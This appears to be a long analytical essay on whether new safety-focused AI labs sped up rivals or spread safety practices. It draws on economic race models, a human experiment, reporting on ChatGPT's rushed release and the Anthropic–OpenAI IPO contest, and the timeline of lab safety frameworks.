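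In Gan's model, an entrant also has no way to make its rivals more careful, which is what Amodei now says Anthropic is for. A side calculation in the paper gives a rough idea of how much such influence might help. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety instead of 5 percent, three racing labs would respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The chance is about the same with two labs that devote 5 percent to safety, so a third lab that persuaded everyone to multiply their safety work by five would return the risk to roughly its level before the lab arrived. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to leave the race as fast as before, since it requires audits but does not limit speed.

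### Whether one careful lab can slow the others

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and existential risk rises. Each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

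Dziuda explains why in an article from the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Altman proposed OpenAI on similar reasoning, that AI was coming anyway. Each firm in the model is right to reason this way, but together they end up in a race that all of them would prefer to avoid.

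The same authors find that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution, and that a government project designed to put safety ahead of speed could encourage private developers to be more careful. A private lab that wants the same prize as its rivals has trouble meeting the conditions for these results, though both seem to support adding a careful newcomer.

A lab's commitment is credible only if rivals can see that the lab is keeping it and would be harmed by breaking it. Outsiders cannot see how a lab divides its computing power between speed and safety, and the lab can usually change its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to slow or stop unilaterally. The government project differs because it does not need to win. Anthropic has to sell Claude to pay for its next model, and it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Safe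 Superintelligence is closer to the government project because it sells nothing, but its investors paid for a chance to win.

Even a perfectly credible lab would achieve only part of what a common rule could. Gan models three racing labs, one of which cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing, the level that would be best for all three. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three obey the same limit, so one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of the benefit. If the careful lab cuts its share only to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

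When one lab slows down, its rivals do not always slow down too. A lab gains most from speed when the contest is close, and one lab falling back can make the contest among the others either closer or more lopsided. Gan finds that, with N labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B. With two labs this always holds. With three, the prize must be more than three times B, and in the main scenario it is exactly three times B. With four, it must be more than eight times B, so at the assumed prize the rivals would speed up slightly. Each new lab therefore makes it less likely that the others will slow down when one does.

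This experiment starts with three labs and restrains one of them. Gan does not test the founder's case, in which a careful third lab joins two others, but the equations give an approximate answer. A lab that spends 0.06 percent of its computing on capability would finish about four years after its rivals, with almost no chance of the prize. If each lab's danger is fixed, the two incumbents face a hurdle of about 7.5 percent whether or not the third lab exists. A lab that holds back this far therefore does little harm but also has little influence. If it stayed close enough to influence the others, it would also give them a reason to hurry.

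OpenAI's original promise to share its research corresponds to another of Gan's results. If all labs published every finding immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the whole danger its research created, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it. But this requires every lab to take part. OpenAI publishing while Google kept its work private is closer to the situation Karpathy complained about in 2018.

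### When two rivals hold each other back

Two profit-seeking firms can also restrain each other without a law. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game in which each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' maximum. While the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's.

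In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind studied keeps both at the safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two limits, either can happen.

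With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would do better if both kept to the safe pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a firm slightly in the lead expects its rival to race whatever happens. Per unit of starting profit, the leader earns 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it keeps to the safe pace until its rival catches up and then races. It therefore races, although it earns only about 1.5 percent more by doing so.

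In this middle range, each firm's expectations of the other determine the outcome. People who found a lab because they distrust the incumbent's chief executive are among the least likely to expect restraint from him, and their distrust can help cause the race they fear. Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. A careful leader is therefore useful here only if the lab behind it is willing to stop racing once they are level.

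Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm whose internal models become visible only after a lag can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. As long as the risk never climbs above the upper limit, pacing in the middle range survives only if the lag is short enough. Faster safety research makes pacing easier: raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same example lowers the two limits to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can restrain each other at much lower levels of danger. This may be the best argument for a safety-focused lab in these models, since such a lab might speed up the growth of safety knowledge for everybody. However, Fudenberg and Koh treat g as given and do not study how a third firm would affect this mutual restraint.

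### Releasing too early or too late

Competition can also delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release a product now or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe product may cause a catastrophe, and its maker bears only part of the harm. Releasing early secures a larger market share and reveals to everyone whether the product is safe. Because the firms use similar methods, their products tend to be both safe or both unsafe.

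If private testing is accurate, the firms would earn more in total by waiting, but each may release early to avoid losing customers to the other. If testing is poor, each may instead wait for the other to release first and learn whether the technology works while its rival bears the risk. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too soon to releasing too late, until the risk is high enough that even two cooperating firms would wait.

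The paper calls the middle outcome "insufficient entry", but "entry" here means an early release, not the founding of a company, and "insufficient" is measured by the firms' joint profit. In the model, when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, society usually does best if neither firm releases early, so a firm may benefit everyone by holding back to learn from its rival. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm, which suits a faulty chatbot better than a system that has escaped its developers' control.

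In one formal model, a race to release becomes more likely the more alike two firms' technologies are. Releasing first to take customers from a rival is worth more when the rival's product is also likely to prove safe, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. This is a problem for founders who come from the incumbent and use similar methods. Anthropic's founders brought many of their methods from OpenAI, which probably made it more likely that the two firms' products would be both safe or both unsafe. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether Anthropic and its rivals actually released products earlier.

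### How people behave in a race game

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had each choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

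Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) set out the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* and reused them in their own study. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points that round and the Safe player 0.6. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of losing it all. The loser always kept the points from the rounds.

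Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They preregistered the prediction that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. People's general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict their choices either.

The result in the title comes from analyses that the researchers added after seeing these failures, using 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Position in the race had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly.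 This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead did not reduce the odds.

The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking and weaker evidence that falling behind makes them take more risks. Both tendencies would matter when a new lab enters a field, since it starts behind and the incumbents watch what it does. But the participants risked only their own winnings, while an AI lab can harm people who never chose to take part. Every race also had two players, so the study did not test the effect of adding a competitor.

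Pham and colleagues did vary the number of players, but the players were AI language models. In races with three to five players, the share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. A model could also recite the rules correctly and still lose track of its position or miscalculate its payoffs. The results may reflect the models' arithmetic more than how companies would respond to a new competitor.

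## Whether new labs sped up their rivals

A new lab can affect its rivals by hiring their researchers, competing for investors, publishing methods they copy, or threatening to release a product first. Companies leave records of what made them hurry, and accounts from inside a rival are the best evidence because outsiders rarely know a lab's original schedule.

### Researchers and their pay

OpenAI was bidding for researchers before it launched, and Altman believed that DeepMind was making counteroffers. The founders first offered $175,000 a year. But OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to a tax filing that the New York Times reported on in 2018. He told the newspaper he had turned down offers several times higher.

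Higher pay speeds up research only over several years, by drawing students and engineers from other fields. At first it just moves a few specialists between labs. New labs probably caused only part of this effect, because Google and Facebook were already competing for the same people. The largest reported offers came from an established company. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. There is fairly good evidence that new labs pushed up pay, but only weak evidence that this sped up their rivals.

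A new lab may matter more for what it lets its researchers do than for adding researchers to the field. Google's leaders spread computing power across many projects, while OpenAI put a large share of its computing power into a few language models. Researchers can therefore have more effect on the field after they move.

### Investors' money

By late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to go public first. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for a potential IPO race with OpenAI*, relaying a Financial Times report, says investors were pressing Anthropic to list before its rival. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's valuation for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed draft listing papers with the US securities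 regulator. OpenAI filed its own a week later.

Reuters reported that month, in an article republished by Inside Retail, that advisers had expected OpenAI to file first and that executives at both companies pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans. Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time. He told her to find a way or hire bankers and lawyers who could, according to three people familiar with the matter. In public, he said he did not want to rush.

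Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale of shares took the total past $107 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the private buyers. Google competes with Anthropic but also profits when Anthropic does well, which should make it somewhat less afraid of losing to Anthropic.

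Two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI had hurried to get commitments from investors before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By December OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and moved its own listing to the first half of 2027, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) quotes an investor in both companies who called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing.

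The two companies hurried their listings because of each other, but none of these accounts links the contest to shorter safety testing or an earlier model release. The contest may even have slowed OpenAI, because a lab that is short of money buys fewer chips. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, and at that rate $20 billion would last less than five months. Landymore points out that AI companies were generally losing value at the time, so Anthropic was only part of the problem.

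Meanwhile, Anthropic has much more money to spend. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) describes both companies' chief executives as hoping to use the IPO proceeds to outpace each other in building superintelligence. The two companies, which have different customers, have probably attracted more money than either could have alone, though nobody knows how much more. This is moderate evidence that Anthropic sped up the field, but it does not show that Anthropic sped up OpenAI.

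### Methods that rivals could copy

Before 2022, OpenAI influenced its rivals mainly through published research. Its GPT models used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The transformer lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others. The GPT models were new mostly in their size. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable settings, and GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion.

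Between the two, in January 2020, OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws. Four of its ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They found that if a developer balances the model's size and its data well, loss falls with the computing power C used in training according to

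loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. A thousand times as much reduces it by 29 percent. The same rule held from very small models to the largest ones tested, with no sign of breaking down. Labs could therefore predict fairly well how much a bigger model would reduce the loss, though the reductions may look small for the computing used.

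Other developers soon used what OpenAI had published. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later an Anthropic founder, helped delay the full release of GPT-2 for about nine months because people might misuse it. During those months a student, Connor Leahy, trained his own version from the published description. In spring 2021 Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea each announced language models somewhat larger than GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind corrected the scaling laws, showing that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on.

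Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later made ChatGPT polite and useful, also came from published work. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, including Amodei, Brown, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, developed an early version together in 2017. Safety researchers at two competing labs gave both companies, and everyone else, a way to make a better product.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI's publications sped up other developers. But Google also published its research, including the transformer, and its researchers might well have reported scaling laws a year or two after OpenAI did. OpenAI's papers appeared before Anthropic existed, so the speedup is an effect of OpenAI's founding, not Anthropic's.

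Founding Anthropic may have reduced this kind of influence. In 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI also stopped sharing its methods. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave almost no technical details, citing both competition and safety. Rivalry made labs keep their methods secret, which slows copying and makes it harder for outsiders to check their work.

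### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

While Anthropic was holding back its first Claude model, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, reportedly because it had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot.

*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 article by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose in Khaleej Times, gives the earliest detailed account of ChatGPT's release. In mid-November 2022, an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a chatbot to the public in two weeks. Some were confused, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which the company planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots. According to people with knowledge of the company, some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first and thought feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. Roose does not say which rivals they had in mind.

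That November, in an Atlantic article about Altman's removal, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders ordered the launch after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The two journalists had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

The fullest account is a Reuters investigation from June 2026. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-November Altman reacted to rumours of Anthropic's project by telling staff to get a chatbot ready fast. One of them, quoted in Inside Retail, remembered the sudden message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". The four also said officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the article, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), Reuters concluded that the boom in generative AI might not have come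 so quickly without the rivalry.

These accounts may share some of the same anonymous sources, so they are not fully independent. But Roose published his about two months after the launch, long before the feud between Altman and Amodei was well known, and his account agrees with the later ones about the two-week order and the fear of a rival. The companies declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives, which is not a denial that rumours of Claude prompted the launch.

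Other accounts describe OpenAI as unsure whether to release a chatbot at all. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog post, quotes a Forbes article in which Brockman said that "none of us were that enamored by it". The team had considered making a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, according to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), an unofficial copy of an interview with the people who built ChatGPT. Two of the interviewees remembered colleagues wanting to wait for a more capable model. These doubts make the story about Anthropic more plausible, since OpenAI would have needed a reason to launch in a hurry.

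Rivals other than Anthropic might also have worried OpenAI. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in mid-November and withdrew it within days because it invented research. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's executives could still have feared coming second to another company, perhaps a few weeks or months later.

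The timing of ChatGPT's release is the strongest evidence that a safety-motivated founding changed a rival's schedule, although the change was modest. If OpenAI had waited to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023, ChatGPT would have come out about fifteen weeks later than it did. The rush brought forward a product but no new capability, because the model behind ChatGPT already existed and GPT-4 arrived at about the time OpenAI had planned. A later launch might also have caused a bigger shock, because the public would have started with a much stronger chatbot.

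In 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for holding Claude back and contrasted that decision with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. If the accounts of November 2022 are right, Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI from reacting to Claude. Holding back a finished model avoids such a reaction only if competitors do not know about the model or do not care, and it is hard to keep a model secret in a small industry where staff move between companies.

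### How Google reacted

Google demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not open it to the general public. It had worried about false or offensive answers and had a search business to protect. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take when releasing AI, and planned a faster review of possible harms. Google announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to users in March. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

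Google's response was racing in the strict sense, because the company planned to take less precaution than before in response to a competitor. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, and seven years later their lab gave Google a reason to move faster. The evidence for OpenAI's effect on Google is strong. Anthropic's effect was indirect and smaller, since at most it made Google start reacting about fifteen weeks earlier.

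The pressure on Google came from Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft was an older company with its own reasons to compete with Google.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic's early restraint led some supporters to believe that it had promised never to advance the state of the art. On 4 March 2024 it released Claude 3, whose largest version, by the company's own figures, scored higher than GPT-4 on many standard tests. People in the AI safety movement then argued about whether Anthropic had broken its word.

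Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first round, was reportedly among those who thought the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. But Anthropic employees told one critic that the company had never explicitly committed to this, though it might have been a general aim a couple of years earlier. The closest written statement is from 2023, when Anthropic said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is much weaker than a promise not to have them.

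An earlier sign that the aim had changed came in April 2023, when TechCrunch published details of an Anthropic presentation to investors. In it, Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day and predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Investors in the earlier rounds may have relied on an impression that the company's leaders did not correct, but the available evidence does not show that the leaders broke a formal promise.

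One defender of Claude 3's release doubted at the time that it would make OpenAI hurry. He reasoned that to release its next model three months sooner, OpenAI would have to shorten pre-training, post-training, safety testing or product development. Cutting either kind of training would produce a worse model and defeat the purpose, so the most likely cuts were to testing and product work. He thought OpenAI was unlikely to make them because Claude 3 was only slightly better than a model that was already a year old, and Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra.

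OpenAI did shorten its safety testing of GPT-4o in spring 2024, but apparently because of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that staff had nine days for the tests, and that executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference in May. GPT-5, the next full generation, did not come out until August 2025, seventeen months after Claude 3. The evidence that Claude 3 sped up OpenAI is therefore weak. Claude 3 might have affected how OpenAI divided its staff and computing power, which outsiders would not have seen.

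### Reasoning models and coding agents

OpenAI, the incumbent, later sped up Anthropic as well. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work in written steps, around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

In 2025 Anthropic took the lead in coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software with little help. It released Claude Code as a preview in February, and OpenAI followed with a similar tool, Codex, in April. Inside Retail reports that after Anthropic released a powerful update late that year, OpenAI moved more resources into Codex and refocused on business customers. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever either lab releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

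This is moderate evidence that Anthropic changed what OpenAI worked on. It is less clear whether the change made OpenAI's models advance faster overall, because engineers who move to Codex leave other projects. But coding agents help labs write the software they use to train later models, so competition over them could speed up AI research even if both labs' budgets stayed the same.

The best-documented order to hurry in this period came in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 drew praise and users. According to internal memos described in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025), OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could make ChatGPT faster and more reliable. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to hurry in those weeks even without Anthropic.

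### The case that the new labs did serious harm

Some of the harshest critics of these foundings share the founders' fears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on AI had begun to cooperate on the danger, and Musk's project made them quarrel over who would own the technology. The founders' emails from 2015 support part of this, because they are mostly about keeping AGI out of Google's hands. The extent of the earlier cooperation is harder to establish. Google's ethics board had met only once, and the emails do not mention any joint plan that the launch would have wrecked.

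In 2025 a critic who had supported newcomers to AI safety research published a long essay charging that the Anthropic group had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. He accuses Amodei's team at OpenAI of scaling up the GPT models much faster than anyone else was prepared to, using about 10,000 times as much computing in three years. He also accuses the same people of then starting a company that said it put safety first but competed on capability. He believes that each of these brought advanced AI so much closer that nothing good the group did later could make up for it.

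His argument about the GPT models depends on what other companies were doing at the time. Google had avoided training on copyrighted text, and even after GPT-3 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, reportedly failed to persuade his superiors to spend much more on language models. Without GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested its $1 billion in 2019, and without that money OpenAI could not have afforded GPT-3. He guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

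The critic also rejects the reason Amodei's circle gave for scaling quickly, which was that a lab in front could take time to make a model safe before releasing it. OpenAI was publishing its results and selling access to its models, so being in front did not give the safety researchers control over what happened next. Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him about how soon GPT-3 would go on sale. If so, his trust in Altman led him to contribute to a speed-up he did not want. Later labs followed the same pattern of recruiting worried engineers, raising money from sympathetic investors and then depending on large technology companies.

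This is a good argument against scaling GPT but a weaker one against founding Anthropic. By January 2021 the GPT-3 paper had been public for seven months. The critic concedes that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, and that none of its releases in the first few years was a major advance on what rivals already had. He replies that "less reckless" is still reckless. That may be a fair criticism of the company's conduct, but it does not show that the company sped up its rivals.

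### What might have happened anyway

Defenders of the new labs answer that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Google had already invented the transformer and built a chatbot. Computing power was getting cheaper every year, so a university or mid-sized company would eventually have been able to afford to train a model like GPT-3. Wealthy investors wanted to back teams like Anthropic's.

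OpenAI's defenders are probably right that large language models would have arrived without it, but they are less convincing about when. Google had a chatbot in 2021 and kept it from the public for nearly two years. Character.AI is better evidence for the defenders, because its founders left Google partly out of frustration at that caution and released a product before ChatGPT. But their site let people talk to invented characters, and it did not start a boom like the one that began with ChatGPT two months later. A reasonable guess is that the boom would have begun within a year or two without OpenAI, but no one can test this.

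Some defenders go further and say that an early start was safer. If every company had declined to train large models while chips kept improving, the first one to try could have jumped a long way at once. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, a company that started five years later could use four times as much for the same money, and researchers would have had no experience with the smaller models in between. This stored-up potential is usually called a hardware overhang. Starting early uses it up gradually, which gives people more time with each generation of systems.

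However, ChatGPT's success also made AI hardware improve faster, because Nvidia and its suppliers invested far more in AI chips after 2022 than they would have without the boom. Starting early therefore used up the existing hardware overhang while helping to create a new one. The defence of starting early works only if the benefit of extra experience with weaker models outweighs the harm of the extra chips. People who think current safety methods are promising will value that experience much more than those who do not.

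The claim that others would have paid for the work comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. He has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His AI shares would gain the most value if AI advances quickly, giving him more to donate when he thinks donations matter most. He accepts as fair the objection that nobody would decline to invest if everyone reasoned like this. The computer scientist Wei Dai did decline to invest in Anthropic, partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. Tallinn says he has tried to imagine a world in which he had also refused and does not find it obviously better.

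Tallinn's argument shows at most that his money was replaceable. The founders were much harder to replace, because few other people had built a model like GPT-3 and were willing to leave together. So even if Anthropic's investors did little harm, its founders may have done more.

Anthropic staff have mostly answered critics with personal testimony. An employee who joined in 2021 replied to the 2025 essay that it was one-sided and that many of its factual claims were wrong. He said he would have resigned and spoken out years earlier if he agreed with it. He added that he knew much that was not public and did not have time to reply in detail. His willingness to argue publicly deserves some weight, but he did not list the errors, and outsiders cannot check information he has not shared.

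Scott Alexander offers a more general defence, that it is useful to keep people worried about safety inside the leading labs. This is convincing for one engineer among thousands, whose refusal to join would delay AI very little, but much less so for the four or five people whose decisions determined whether OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020.

### Why rising test scores cannot show who caused them

AI models have improved very quickly since Anthropic entered the field. Critics see this as an acceleration that the new labs caused, while defenders see it as a trend that began before them. No chart of the best model's scores over time can show which explanation is right.

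Suppose that each lab will reach a certain ability within the next 12 months, that every date is equally likely, and that the labs work independently. With n labs, the first reaches it after 12/(n + 1) months on average, which is 4 months with two labs and 3 months with three. A third lab therefore brings the expected date forward by a month even if the other two change nothing. An observer who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the new lab had made its rivals speed up.

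Suppose the third lab takes staff and chips from the other two, so that all three need up to 16 months. The first arrival then comes after 16/4, or 4 months on average, the same as with two labs. The chart would show no change, even though each lab would be working more slowly than the original two did. If rivals sped up because they were racing, that could also hide the effect of losing staff.

Economists who study competition usually measure the effect of a new competitor by comparing markets, such as air routes that gained a new airline and similar routes that did not. AI has no separate market for comparison, since the leading labs sell to the same customers around the world and learn from one another's papers and products. Other things also changed at about the time the new labs entered. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Nvidia kept releasing better chips.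 Any of these could have produced a faster trend after 2021. Labs that buy the same new chips will also tend to release stronger models at about the same time, even if they ignore each other.

The accounts of November 2022 matter because evidence about decisions is more useful than evidence about scores. Journalists obtained these accounts from unnamed people, in some cases years later. OpenAI's own messages from those two weeks would show whether Altman mentioned Anthropic when he gave the order, and what date he would otherwise have chosen. The founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 became public only because Musk sued, and nobody has published a comparable set from 2022.

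## Whether new labs raised safety standards at their rivals

Rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic made OpenAI hurry. Anthropic's founders hoped their precautions would spread between companies in much the same way, through what they call a race to the top.

### How one lab's caution is supposed to spread

When a new lab adopts a precaution and keeps growing, the rest of the industry sees that the precaution doesn't prevent growth. Researchers who care about safety then prefer to work at that lab, business customers ask other suppliers whether they take the same precaution, and officials have a working example to write into law. The other labs copy the precaution to avoid looking careless, and the new lab then needs another one to stand out.

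In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic had invested in it early, when it had no commercial use. He encouraged recruits who joined because of this work to tell the other companies why, and he said those companies soon started interpretability teams too.

How far a precaution spreads should depend on its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose $20 million a year in contracts and good recruits without a published safety policy, and that maintaining one costs $5 million. The rival will publish one. But if following the policy then requires a three-month delay that costs $500 million, the rival will not wait just to avoid losing $20 million. Documents, tests and research teams should therefore spread more easily than delays. Even a modest running cost can be a problem.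 In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that filters against biological weapons took up close to 5 percent of the cost of serving some Claude models, and he worried that competitors could save money by removing theirs.

Competition leads labs to fix faults that customers notice. As *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out, unreliable models upset customers, and once one company finds a fix, the others have to follow. In April 2025, for example, Altman promised quick repairs to a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. But customers cannot see that a lab guards its models poorly against theft, or that an unreleased model has escaped from a test environment.

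Some customers penalise caution. Anthropic's terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to renegotiate these limits and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour, calling the government's conduct illegal retaliation. Rivals could conclude that Anthropic's limits were sincere, but also that copying them might lead to a court fight.

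### The spread of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for handling models as they become more dangerous. The company names worrying abilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, tests new models for them, and says in advance which safeguards it must have before going further. The first from a major lab was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels adapted from biologists' levels for handling dangerous germs.

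OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any that remained critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework five months later. Anthropic's supporters treat this order as evidence that its rivals copied it, but governments and outside evaluators were pressing all three companies during the same months.

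| Date | Labs | Governments and evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including all three labs, promise safety testing before release | The White House obtains the promises |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | ARC Evals, later METR, publishes its own explanation of such policies a week afterwards |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces a Preparedness team and says it is writing a policy | The UK asks companies for their safety policies and publishes a guide to good practice |
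| November 2023 | Lab leaders attend the summit | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Days later, 16 companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish frameworks |

Dubach thinks the similarities may come from parallel development under the same regulatory pressure, and the dates alone cannot rule this out. OpenAI announced its plan five weeks after Anthropic's policy, but also a week before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI could instead have heard the idea from ARC Evals, which had consulted with several leading companies on policies of this kind.

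OpenAI's internal documents could show which explanation is right. A draft from before 19 September 2023 would show that the company was already working on a framework, while messages about losing recruits or looking worse than Anthropic would be evidence of imitation. The dates when companies released their frameworks are a weaker test, but outsiders can check them. If companies were copying Anthropic, its closest competitors should have moved first and the others should have followed at scattered times. If they were responding to governments, their frameworks should have appeared together around official deadlines.

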